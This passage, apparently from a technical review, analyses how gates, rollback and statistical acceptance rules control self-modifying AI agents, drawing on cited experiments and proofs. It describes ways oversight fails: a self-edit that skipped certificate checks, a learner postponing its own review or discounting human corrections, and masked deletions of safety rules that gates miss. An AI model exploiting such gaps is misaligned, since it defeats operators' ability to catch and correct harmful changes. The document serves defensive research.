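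Shang and colleagues also removed one check at a time. Without the replay, the final score fell by 10 percentage points. Without the second gate it fell by 8, so skills that were harmless alone must have interfered with one another. It fell by 4 points without the language model's review and by 2 without the format check. *MultiEvoSkill* (2026) reports a similar ordering for a different skill system with five gates. On its WikiHow benchmark, removing any one of the three gates that test behaviour lowered the score by 13 to 15 points, while removing either of the two that check structure lowered it by 2 to 7. Checks on how a change reads take few resources and are worth having, but a gate that relies on them alone loses most of the benefit.

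The results of Shang and colleagues have several limitations. The confidence intervals are about 30 points wide and overlap in the middle rounds, so the argument depends on the shapes of the two curves. The agent also wrote its skills from the same 50 tasks used to score it, which inflates the scores in both conditions. On 25 held-out tasks, the gated skills raised the score from 32% to 44%, but the baseline was the starter skills, not the ungated collection. On a second benchmark of 200 short tasks, the ungated collection scored 65.5% and the gated one 69.0%, a difference of seven tasks. The gate's advantage therefore seems large on long, multi-step tasks and modest on short ones.

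### Rollback as a delayed veto

With rollback, the evaluator refuses a change after a trial, so it can judge the change by what followed it. Jürgen Schmidhuber developed an early version, the success-story algorithm, in the 1990s. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) gives the fullest account.

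Their learner collects reward over a single life and can modify its own policy, the rules by which it chooses actions. Before each modification, it saves the old values on a stack, a list from which it can remove only the newest entry. From time to time, it calculates its average reward per unit of time since its newest surviving modification and compares this with the average since the modification before that. If the newer average is not higher, the learner restores the old values and repeats the test on the next entry down.

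Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂, …, tₖ be the times of the surviving modifications, oldest first. After each evaluation, the following criterion holds:

> R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < … < (R(t) − R(tₖ))/(t − tₖ)

Reward has come in faster since each surviving modification than since the one before it.

Suppose a learner has earned 100 points in 100 hours. It modified itself at hour 40, when it had 30 points, and again at hour 80, when it had 80. Since the second modification it has earned 20 points in 20 hours, or 1 per hour. Since the first it has earned 70 points in 60 hours, or about 1.17 per hour. The second modification fails the test, so the learner undoes it. It keeps the first, because 1.17 is more than the lifetime average of 1.

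This method needs no test set and no forecast. It also gives a modification credit for later ones that it made possible, which Schmidhuber (1997) describes in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* as a basis for learning how to learn. The Gödel machine instead judges a rewrite beforehand and makes it only after a proof. *Goedel Machines* describes the success-story algorithm as measuring the usefulness of past modifications, but not necessarily encouraging the provably best ones.

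As a safety mechanism, the algorithm has serious gaps. It counts only reward, so it keeps harmful modifications that speed up reward. It also judges each modification on a single observation, the reward since the modification took effect, and the learner can't rerun that period without the modification. The learner's own policy can also decide when an evaluation takes place. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) presents this as a strength because the learner can extend the trial until its statistics are reliable, but it could also let a system postpone its own review.

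Another weakness of the criterion is that a late evaluation can undo a good change because a bad one followed it. This would happen to the ungated agent of Shang and colleagues if each round's score were its reward and the algorithm evaluated the agent after round 4. The average score is 52 since the round 4 skills arrived, 57 since the round 3 skills, 58 since the round 2 skills, and 55.5 since the round 1 skills. The algorithm would correctly undo round 4. It would then also undo round 3, because 57 is less than 58, even though the agent did best with those skills.

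### What remains after a rollback

The stack removes the newest modifications first, so no modification can outlast one it was built on. This is a great advantage over the usual cleanup, in which an operator who finds a bad skill in a library deletes that skill and keeps the rest, including any skills built on it.

Shang and colleagues tested this kind of deletion on the ungated collection after round 5, when the agent's score had fallen 12.3 points from its peak. Deleting the eight skills they had identified as harmful recovered 1.7 points, less than one task in 50. Also deleting every skill derived from those eight recovered 6.7 points, but this required a record of which skills came from which, and existing skill libraries do not keep one. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in the version control program Git had led the agent to write two more, for merging and rebasing.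 Those two remained after the experimenters deleted the original, and the agent still failed four of seven Git tasks.

Shang and colleagues' experiment shows that deleting the source is a poor substitute for restoring a complete earlier version. Their conclusion that no later operation could restore the earlier state is too strong, because if the operator had saved the whole collection at round 3, restoring it should bring back a score near 62%. Full restoration also removes the good skills added since, and the operator has to know which round to return to.

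Restoring a complete version is also not enough once changes have spread to other models trained on the system's outputs. Gong and colleagues cite research in which models passed on traits through generated data that did not visibly express them, so searching the data for the bad behaviour might find nothing. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found much more work on admitting and containing changes than on repairing anything derived from them, or on whether a repaired system stays repaired once it starts changing again.

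Restoring a saved copy of an AI system does not reverse the system's effects on the outside world. In Gong and colleagues' example of an electricity grid, reverting an unsafe controller does not stop a cascade of failures already under way. On a smaller scale, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that an operator can restore a robot's software, but not an object the robot has damaged. Grippers also wear and calibration drifts during practice, so the restored software runs on a slightly different machine.

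### The price of refusals

The evidence so far favours gates, but a gate also refuses good changes. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often bad changes were accepted and good ones refused. Their agents traded in simulated markets, based partly on public price data from the Binance exchange, and could revise a written skill document after each practice episode. The researchers compared an open acceptance rule with a safeguarded one, which required improvement and guarded against regressions. They then tested every proposed revision, including the refused ones, on new market episodes.

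| Result on new episodes | Open rule | Safeguarded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commits | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Missed improvements | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that improved results | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Share of the available gain realised | 69.0% | 47.2% |
| Agreement between validation and new episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved harmful commits even though validation was no better at predicting how an update would turn out, agreeing with later results about 56% of the time under both rules. Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards helped mainly by accepting fewer updates. In a companion comparison, the rate at which the agent saved updates fell by 61 percentage points. The safeguards were still more selective than a random veto, because the share of accepted updates that improved results tripled.

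Having more candidates did not make up for weak validation. With four candidates instead of one, the best candidate improved, but the gap between it and the saved update widened, and performance under altered market conditions fell by 1.46 points on the benchmark's scale. For comparison, the best complete method beat an agent that never learned by only 0.54 points under such conditions.

If both error percentages refer to the same set of decisions, the safeguards missed about 2.7 improvements for each harmful commit they prevented. By the earlier value calculation, they are worth using if the average harmful commit would lose more than about 2.7 times the value that a missed improvement would have added. In the companion comparison, the safeguarded agents still performed better, by 0.37 points under familiar conditions and 1.42 under altered ones, and they forgot less of what they had learned.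 These results come from trading simulations with five updates each, and the balance could differ in other work.

The same figures can also be used to argue for a light gate. An evaluator that is right 56% of the time gives weak grounds for rejecting an improvement, and users go without the improvement while it is being checked. Testing also takes a lot of computation. SkillBoost, the most successful method in the trading experiment, generates several candidates and tests each against the current version. It used 121 million tokens (the units of text that language models process), while an agent that never learned used 34 million. Where an operator can restore the old version in a minute, it may be more efficient to let changes through and reverse the few that go wrong.

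A wrongly refused skill can stay in quarantine and get another chance, whereas a wrongly accepted one can shape every skill written after it. In the experiment by Shang and colleagues, the ungated agent led only in round 2, by one task out of 50. A gate also adds computation only once per change, while a bad skill adds it on every later job. By round 5, the ungated agent was using 1.19 million tokens per attempt and the gated one 0.94 million, though these figures exclude what the gate itself used. Shang and colleagues treat the replay as needing no language model calls, but that can only be true of the scoring, because the replay runs the agent itself.

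The case for a strict gate is convincing for changes that others will build on, but much weaker for changes that leave nothing behind. A light gate is reasonable where rollback restores everything that matters. Where rollback can't do that, an operator whose gate rejects too many good changes should first try to improve the evaluator, because loosening the rule would let harmful changes through along with the good ones.

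### A prompt edit, a skill and a weight update

Suppose an AI customer service agent edits its prompt to shorten its greeting. The operator can restore the old text in seconds, and complaints would show up within hours. Refusing a good edit of this kind does little harm, but there may be dozens a day, and having a person approve each one would take a lot of time. Rollback suits edits like this. For edits to the wording of internal progress notes, monitoring alone would be enough.

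In the Hyperagents experiment, the instruction to skip certificate checks was also a prompt edit, so file type alone cannot determine whether an edit needs review. A simple rule can send a reviewer any edit that mentions security, permissions or spending, along with any it cannot classify. While a new prompt is on trial, the agent should not write skills or produce training data under it.

A new reusable skill is also plain text, but it is hard to undo once the agent has written other skills with it in the prompt. Skills can also arrive quickly. Shang and colleagues' ungated agent had 35 after one round. Wrongly refusing a skill does little harm as long as the skill stays in quarantine. These answers point to an automatic veto based on a replay against the parent, followed by a test of the whole collection. The system should also record which skills were in the prompt when it wrote each new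 one, so that an operator who later finds a bad skill can trace its descendants. A skill that needs new access rights should go to a person even if it passes every test, because, as Chen and colleagues write, being useful does not give a skill permission for broader reuse.

An operator who saved the old model can restore it exactly after a weight update, but the change is less reversible than this suggests. A reviewer cannot read the update, some of its effects may appear only in rare situations, and other models may learn from the new model's outputs before the operator restores the old one. In experiments that Gong and colleagues cite, deliberately planted behaviours survived later safety training. Large updates are rare, and refusing one may waste an expensive training run. The designer should therefore hold the update for review after automatic tests have removed the plain failures. If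 the reviewer approves it, the operator can give the new model a small share of the work first and keep the old one ready.

A system that adjusts its weights every hour would overwhelm any reviewer. It could instead train an isolated branch for a week and submit the result as one change. The reviewer then makes one decision instead of 168, but that decision covers a whole week of adjustments. If the branch turns out worse than its parent, it will be harder to find the hour in which it went wrong.

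## Setting the rule for accepting a change

A gate that is rarely wrong can still admit many harmful changes if it makes enough decisions. If it admits 1% of the harmful changes it receives, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% after 100 harmful proposals and over 99% after 500. An acceptance rule therefore has to limit errors over the whole run as well as in each decision. It also has to specify what the evidence must show, because a change that really raises a score may still be unsafe.

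### Risk budgets

Let δₙ be the gate's false acceptance rate at decision n. A risk budget B is a cap on the sum of these rates over all N decisions:

> δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N ≤ B

The sum is the number of harmful changes the operator would expect to accept if every proposal were harmful. If 2% of proposals are harmful, the expected number is 2% of the sum. This makes the budget cautious, but the operator can keep to it without knowing how many harmful changes the proposer will suggest. That number is hard to predict because accepted changes also alter the proposer.

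At a constant rate of 1%, a budget of 1 lasts for 100 decisions. After that, the operator can send every change to a person. The operator can instead make the gate stricter from the start, but then it also refuses more good changes.

### Finite risk and endless progress

How much progress a risk budget allows is the subject of Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*. The model has a gate that runs for ever. Let tₙ be the share of safe changes that it accepts at decision n. "Safe" does not imply useful here, so the model counts harmless changes as progress even if they improve nothing. Scrivens requires that

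> δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite.

Under the limit on risk, there is some chance that the gate never accepts a harmful change, even if every proposal is harmful. The requirement of endless progress rules out meeting this limit by refusing every proposal.

These requirements conflict when safe and unsafe changes can produce the same evidence. Let P⁺ be the probability distribution of the evidence (a test score, for example) for safe changes, and P⁻ the distribution for unsafe ones. If A is the set of results that the gate accepts, then t = P⁺(A) and δ = P⁻(A). Scrivens assumes that the distributions overlap, meaning that unsafe changes can produce any result that safe changes can. Let ℓ be the likelihood ratio of a result, which is its probability for a safe change divided by its probability for an unsafe one. The proof has three steps.

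1. The share of safe changes accepted is the integral of ℓ over the accepted results, weighted by how often unsafe changes produce them: t = ∫_A ℓ dP⁻.
2. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, gives t ≤ (∫ ℓ^α dP⁻)^(1/α) · P⁻(A)^((α−1)/α) for any number α above 1.
3. The integral of ℓ^α depends on the two distributions but not on the gate, so its root is a constant, C. The other factor is a power of δ.

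The result is

> tₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β, with β = (α − 1)/α.

C equals exp(βD), where D is the Rényi divergence of order α, a measure of how much P⁺ differs from P⁻. D must be finite. Since β lies between 0 and 1, t can fall more slowly than δ, but it still approaches zero as δ does.

A power-law schedule lowers the false acceptance rate as δₙ = c/nᵖ, with p above 1 so that the rates have a finite sum. The inequality then gives tₙ ≤ C·c^β/n^(pβ). These bounds also have a finite sum if pβ is above 1, which holds when α > p/(p − 1). In that case, the gate keeps total risk finite but stops making progress. If it keeps accepting a fixed share of safe changes, δₙ cannot fall below a fixed positive level, and the total risk is infinite.

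For example, suppose δₙ = 0.1/n² and the evidence for safe and unsafe changes follows two bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The best possible gate accepts 39% of safe changes at the first decision, 1.8% at the tenth and 0.05% at the hundredth. In an endless run of safe proposals, it would accept about 1.2 in total, on average.

This result does not apply to schedules that fall more slowly. If δₙ = 1/(n ln² n) from n = 3 onwards, the rates still have a finite sum, but the sum of δₙ^β is infinite, so the inequality no longer limits progress. Scrivens accepts that the best classifier can then meet both requirements in principle, and for two overlapping bell curves it does. An appendix extends the impossibility to every schedule with a finite sum, but its proof only bounds progress over N decisions by a quantity that grows with N, which does not show that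 the infinite sum is finite. The impossibility holds for power laws, but an operator can choose a different schedule.

### What a budget allows in a finite run

For N decisions and a budget B, Scrivens derives the largest number of safe changes that a gate can expect to accept:

> U = N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

Here U is calculated on the assumption that all N proposals are safe. B/N is the false acceptance rate at each decision, because dividing the budget equally is the best policy. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Δ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, so a better evaluator has a larger Δ.

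With N = 100 and B = 1, the allowed rate is 1%. Only 1% of harmful changes score more than 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so the threshold has to be there. If Δ = 1, that threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the average for safe changes, and about 9% of safe changes exceed it.

| Proposals | Allowed false acceptance rate | Safe changes accepted, Δ = 1 | Safe changes accepted, Δ = 2 |
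|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 18 | 138 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 33 | 428 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 87 | about 2,950 |

With Δ = 1, having 10,000 times as many proposals gives fewer than ten times as many accepted changes.

These totals are low partly because the budget has to hold even if every proposal is harmful. Suppose an operator knows that 20 of 1,000 proposals are harmful and is willing to accept one of them on average. The gate can then use a false acceptance rate of 5% and, with Δ = 1, accept about 254 of the 980 safe changes instead of 18. This gain depends on the number of harmful proposals staying near 20.

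The formula also keeps Δ fixed, as if the evaluator always had the same amount of evidence. If the overlap comes from random noise, the evaluator can repeat its tests and average the results, which multiplies Δ by √k for k independent tests. With 23 tests per change, each with Δ = 1, the gate could accept just over half of a million safe proposals within the same budget of 1. Repetition does not help against harm that none of the tests can detect.

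Δ may also shrink during a run if the proposer learns to make changes that pass the tests. The formula for the finite limit uses the same two curves at every decision, although Scrivens presents the limit as not assuming that the distributions stay the same.

### Accepting only what can be proved safe

Scrivens proposes replacing the classifier with a verifier, which accepts a change only if it can prove that the change is safe. A sound verifier has a false acceptance rate of zero, so it never uses up its budget. However, it also rejects every safe change that it cannot prove safe.

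The verifier in the paper starts from a version of the system known to be safe by a margin m. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much the system's behaviour can change per unit of change in its parameters. It accepts any parameter change shorter than r = m/L. For example, suppose a robot stays at least 30 cm from every obstacle on a set of test journeys, and a parameter change of length 1 can shift its path by at most 100 cm. Any change shorter than 0.3 then keeps the robot clear of the obstacles on those journeys. The verifier only has to measure the length of each change, which takes almost no computation.

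Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, allowing changes only to 147,456 parameters in a small add-on. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes inside the accepted region were safe, and the verifier accepted about 35% of safe changes overall.

The claim of zero false acceptances depends on L being a true upper limit. Scrivens estimated L from 100 random probes and multiplied the result by five, which is prudent but doesn't prove that the limit holds. At the usual 95% confidence level, 50 successes in 50 trials are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. The formula would have given a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. For networks of up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculates L mathematically, so the guarantee doesn't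 depend on an estimate.

The contrast between classifiers and verifiers is also less fundamental than the paper suggests. The verifier is a rule that accepts or rejects changes, and the theorem covers all such rules if the evidence overlaps. No harmful change lies inside the region the verifier accepts, so the overlap assumption fails there and the theorem does not apply. A classifier that measured the same distance could do equally well, because the advantage comes from knowing a region that contains no harmful changes.

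### Eighteen classifiers

In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested eighteen classifier set-ups on a 240-parameter neural network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. About 19% of random changes left this controller safe.

Three of the classifiers ran as gates for 500 rounds. A small, fixed neural network accepted 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones. When the experimenter retrained it every 50 rounds, it soon rejected every change. A hybrid gate with an adaptive safety boundary accepted 5% of safe changes and 9% of unsafe ones, which is worse than vetoing at random. The other fifteen set-ups combined standard methods with different descriptions of the change. One network classified all its training examples correctly but still accepted many unsafe changes in the test.

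Scrivens correctly concludes that all eighteen classifiers fail the two requirements, but this is not strong evidence for the theorem. Most of the classifiers kept a roughly constant false acceptance rate, and any constant rate above zero has an infinite sum. The experiment would have tested the theorem better if the classifiers had become stricter over time. It does show that these classifiers could barely distinguish safe from unsafe changes.

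The comparison with the verifier is also uneven. The verifier correctly accepted all 500 changes in its own test, but those changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged. All 500 were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have scored the same. For changes as large as those the classifiers judged, the verifier accepts fewer than one in a million.

Small steps can still add up if the system fully checks a new starting point whenever it reaches the edge of the accepted region. With this method, a simulated robot arm improved steadily in five runs. When the experimenter added obstacles, four of five runs had no false acceptances, but the fifth had six in 400 checks. The method also followed Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, through 200 training steps. The verifier accepted 158 steps by distance alone, and a test of ten harmful prompts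 found no problem at the other 42. In a repeat with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 full checks and was unsafe by that test when the run ended.

Both papers are preprints by a single author, and the empirical paper takes its framework from the theoretical one. The basic inequality is standard mathematics and seems secure. The practical conclusion is that safety gates should rely on verification, but this holds only where someone can define safety as a measurable margin. Distance from an obstacle is such a margin, but nobody has one for whether a coding agent deceives its operators. Even an ideal verifier would have to refuse some safe changes, because no program can decide every property of every possible change.

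### Picking a lucky winner

Many self-modifying systems use a much simpler rule, often called greedy acceptance, which keeps a change if it scores better than the current version on a small test set. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analyse the error this causes. When a system tests several candidates and picks the one with the highest score, that score tends to be partly due to luck, which does not carry over to new tasks.

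Suppose there are K candidates. Let s be the standard deviation of their true effects, and e the standard deviation of the measurement error that varies between them. On a fresh test set, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

> κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the expected highest value among K draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.03 for four candidates. If s is 2 percentage points and e is 6, the measured gain is almost 6 points too high. With 16 times as many test items, e falls to 1.5 and the overstatement to just under 1 point.

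Accepting only positive results adds to the bias when most proposals are harmful. A change that truly lowers performance by one standard error still passes about 16% of the time, when chance raises its measured result by more than the loss, and it is then recorded as an improvement.

In Hu and Tang's preregistered main experiment, Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions for three kinds of task. The system produced four candidates per round and used the same test items to score them in every round. The experimenters also measured accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. The system's final score exceeded its accuracy on those 600 items by 13 to 20 points when it used 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

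A larger test set also led to better instructions on TREC, a question-sorting task, where the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It made no clear difference on school maths problems.

Stricter acceptance rules did not help over whole runs. A rule that chose the winner on half of the test items and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points behind greedy acceptance. A rule based on estimates from a pilot run finished 2.1 points behind, though neither difference was statistically clear. A conventional significance test did worse on TREC, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one, because it rejected many real improvements.

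One possible explanation is that greedy acceptance partly corrects itself. A version that won by luck has an inflated score, so the next candidate has to beat that score on the same test items. Hu and Tang found results consistent with this, but they did not isolate the cause.

Their most useful recommendation is to report gains using 64 items that are kept out of the selection process and used only to score the starting version and the current one. In their runs with 16 test items, this used about a tenth of the evaluation budget and removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points.

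### Betting on a change

A system that tests hundreds of changes on the same noisy test set will accept some that have no real benefit, just as a researcher who tests hundreds of hypotheses will find some false positives. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) addresses this error by setting a standard of evidence for each change.

The gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and ignores tasks on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, on each remaining task, bets half of its current stake on the new version. A task that only the new version solves multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a task that only the old version solves halves it. The gate stops testing and accepts the change as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however many tasks the gate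 runs.

Eight wins in a row are enough to accept a change. With one loss, the new version needs ten wins. The guarantee covers each change separately, so 200 worthless changes could still lead to ten false acceptances on average. Lowering that average to one requires a target of 200, which takes 14 wins in a row.

Shawn tested PACE with Qwen2.5 models that edited their own prompts. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was the only large improvement available. On school maths problems, greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no benefit on separate tasks. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied at random. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model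 lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made fewer than one change per run on average.

A simpler paired test with a fixed number of tasks did almost as well in these experiments. PACE also missed part of a smaller improvement, gaining 14 points where greedy acceptance gained 18. The experiments used three to five runs each, on models with at most 3 billion parameters. The loss of accuracy under greedy acceptance did not recur in Hu and Tang's registered study. There is good evidence that PACE prevents pointless changes, but weaker evidence that it produces a better system.

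### Counting what a change breaks

An average score can also hide losses. If an edit fixes ten tasks and breaks nine that used to work, the score rises and greedy acceptance keeps the edit. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, designed a gate that counts the two groups separately. Let w be the number of tasks the edit fixes, b the number it breaks, and S the number the current version already solves. SAGE accepts the edit only if

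> w − λb > 0, p < α, and b/S ≤ τ.

The number of fixes needed to make up for one broken task is λ, which is at least 1. If an edit fixes w tasks and breaks b, the p-value is the chance of seeing at least w fixes among the w + b changed results if the edit were only good enough for its fixes to offset the tasks it breaks. SAGE accepts the edit only if p is below α. An edit also may not break more than a share τ of the solved tasks, however many others it fixes.

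With λ = 1, an edit that fixes five tasks and breaks three has a p-value of 0.36, so SAGE would reject the edit at the usual threshold of 0.05. An edit that fixes eight tasks and breaks none has a p-value of 0.004.

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with greedy acceptance on five benchmarks and four language models, using the same method to propose edits. In 19 of the 20 combinations, accepted edits broke a smaller share of solved tasks under SAGE, and in the other the shares were equal. With DeepSeek-V4 on the LiveMath benchmark, SAGE reduced this share from 36.5% to 0% and raised the final score from 34.15 to 48.78. SAGE also had the highest final score in all 20 combinations, which matters more because rejecting every edit would also keep solved tasks from breaking.

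This conflicts with Hu and Tang's finding that stricter rules do not improve whole runs. But SAGE judged edits to longer skill documents, where a single edit often broke many working tasks, so a strict rule probably helps more there than it does for a one-sentence instruction. Hu and Tang registered their study in advance, which makes their result harder to dismiss, while SAGE covers a wider range of benchmarks.

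### Limiting what the system can fit

A different error arises when a system makes itself more flexible. A learner that draws a curve to separate two kinds of points can fit its examples better with a more complicated curve. With enough flexibility, it can fit 20 examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it will label a twenty-first correctly.

Small increases in a system's capacity, a measure of how many different patterns it can fit, can each improve its score but add up to a system that no longer learns reliably from the data it has. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) propose a two-gate rule to prevent this. A change must improve performance on separate validation data by at least a margin τ, and it must keep capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. They prove that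 a self-modifying learner keeps its general guarantee of learning from examples if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the versions it could reach, taken together.

The theorem assumes all the data come from one unchanging source and that the validation data are independent of the training data. A system that reuses its validation set every round, as Hu and Tang's did, breaks the independence assumption. The capacity of a large language model with tools and memory is also hard to calculate, which makes the cap hard to enforce. The guarantee covers only learning, so a system with this guarantee can still learn to do something harmful.

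### A real gain can still be unsafe

PACE and SAGE both start from the assumption that a change brings no gain and look for evidence that it does. A safety test should start from the assumption that the change is harmful. A small or careless test that starts from the assumption of safety will usually pass the change, because it finds too little evidence of harm.

An edit that breaks none of 20 solved tasks passes SAGE's limit on broken tasks, but its true breakage rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 tasks without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of harm that the tasks can reveal.

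Better evidence of a gain can make a harmful change more likely to pass. In the Hyperagents experiment, more tests on the poisoned benchmark would probably have confirmed the gain from skipping certificate checks. Larger test batches can also lead a gate to accept more changes that delete safeguards.

Some harm may not appear in current behaviour. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections. Over several changes, it reduces the weight it gives corrections towards zero while its task performance keeps improving. Each change could pass a test for real gains, and the system would still behave well on familiar safety tests. They suggest testing how much a batch of corrections still changes the system. This is a proposal in a position paper, but it would catch a loss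 that neither kind of test measures.

An operator therefore needs separate rules for gains and for harm, which need not be equally strict. If a change is harmless, accepting it by mistake wastes some computation and can lower performance a little. Hu and Tang's results suggest that a larger test set is often a better remedy for such mistakes than a stricter rule. The risk budget should apply to the safety test.

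Running the test for gains first can also make the budget last longer. Suppose it removes 900 of 1,000 proposals. The safety gate then makes only 100 decisions, so a budget of 1 allows a false acceptance rate of 1% instead of 0.1%. With Δ = 1, the gate can accept about 9% of the safe changes that reach it, compared with 1.8% if it tested all 1,000 proposals.

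## Finding harm that builds up across accepted changes

A risk budget limits how many harmful changes a gate lets through, but a system can also become unsafe through changes that are each too small to refuse. Suppose an agent handles 98% of sensitive requests safely, and the gate refuses any change that lowers this figure by more than 2 percentage points from the previous version. Twenty changes that each lower it by half a point all pass under this rule, and the agent ends at 88%. If the gate had compared each candidate with the original agent, the same 2-point limit would have stopped the fifth change.

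A real gate would probably not detect losses of this size, because with 500 test requests, chance alone typically shifts the measured difference between two versions by almost a point.

### Six reminders

*HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) describes a system that revises an agent's harness using records of the agent's work. A language model called the Critic reviews each proposed edit, and fixed checks then determine whether to commit it. One check rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it previously solved.

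On the telecoms part of a customer service benchmark, the system added a "reminder" rule to the harness in each of rounds 2 to 6. The agent's compliance score rose from 89.5% to 100% by round 4, then fell to 94.7% by round 6 as newer rules conflicted with older ones. In round 7 the Critic flagged that all five earlier edits were of the same kind, but approved a sixth because most of the improvements predicted for the earlier edits had occurred and the check had recorded no regressions. Compliance then fell to 80.7%. By round 9 the system had identified the conflict and replaced the reminders.

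The check missed the build-up because it counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in either of two attempts. If the agent's chance of success on a task falls from 95% to 70%, its chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts falls only from 99.8% to 91%. An edit can therefore make the agent less reliable on many tasks while turning very few of them from solved to failed.

The same check did worse on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants with tasks that call for conflicting behaviour. With GPT-5.4, a single harness scored 73.8% in round 4 but 49.5% after 15 rounds, even though every committed edit had passed the check. The system did much better when it kept several versions of the harness, sent each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks, and tested each edit only on the tasks of its own version. That run ended at 87.4% and used 25% fewer tokens. Both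 runs were scored on the tasks that guided the edits, so the decline of the single harness is more convincing than the success of the separate versions.

### A measured score that rises while the true score falls

Accepted changes can also do harm even when they don't conflict and the gate measures its score perfectly. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for programs that a gate tests under a time limit. The measured score is the number of tasks a program solves within the limit, and the true score is the number it would solve without the limit. In Proposition 2's chain of k updates, for 2k tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

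With six tasks, the chain looks like this:

| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved, but too slowly | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and breaks another. The faster task adds a point to the score, but the broken one had been too slow to count, so breaking it does not lower the score. This can happen without a hostile proposer or a program that reacts to the gate's decision, which the paper's impossibility theorems rely on. Comparing each version with the original would not reveal the harm either, because the original has the lowest measured score.

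The proof shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would arise. Still, the same trade seems plausible wherever a test has a cut-off. If a benchmark gives a coding agent ten minutes per bug, for example, the gate may favour edits that replace careful investigation with quick patches.

### Safeguards that cover for one another

A system can also lose protection without any visible change in its behaviour. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) gave agents several safety rules against the same harm, then studied which rules a gate would allow the system to delete.

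One of their two environments was AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent carries out tasks for a user. The agent's notes contained login details. In some tasks the notes were a trap, because the login for the relevant app belonged to someone else. The harness had four safeguards:

- a label on each note naming its owner
- a rule to use a noted login only if it matched the user's own
- a rule to check the account after logging in
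- a general rule to use only the user's own credentials.

The other environment, OpsSim, simulated an operations service in which the agent had to delete stale entries. The trap was a suggested shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. The four safeguards were instructions to stay within the scope of the request, ask the owner before deleting, avoid administrator rights, and do a trial run before any broad deletion. In both environments, a fixed program rather than a language model checked whether harm had occurred.

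The experimenters measured the rate of harm for all 16 combinations of the four safeguards. They called a harness protected if the agent did harm in at most 5% of trap tasks. The margin of a protected harness is the smallest number of deletions that would leave it unprotected. A deletion is masked if the harness is protected both before and after it.

In AppWorld with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model, either the owner label or the matching rule was enough on its own to prevent nearly all the harm, while the other two safeguards only reduced it. The full harness had a margin of 2 because it would still be protected if the system deleted one of the two stronger safeguards, but not if it deleted both.

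This makes a masked deletion very hard to detect. When the experimenters ran the harness before and after such a deletion on the same trap tasks, the later version did harm and the earlier one did not in 1.6% of cases. For deletions that left the harness unprotected, the figure was 42%. A gate usually tested each change on 40 tasks, about four of them traps, so the difference made by a masked deletion would show up in only about 6% of decisions.

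### What ten gate rules left behind

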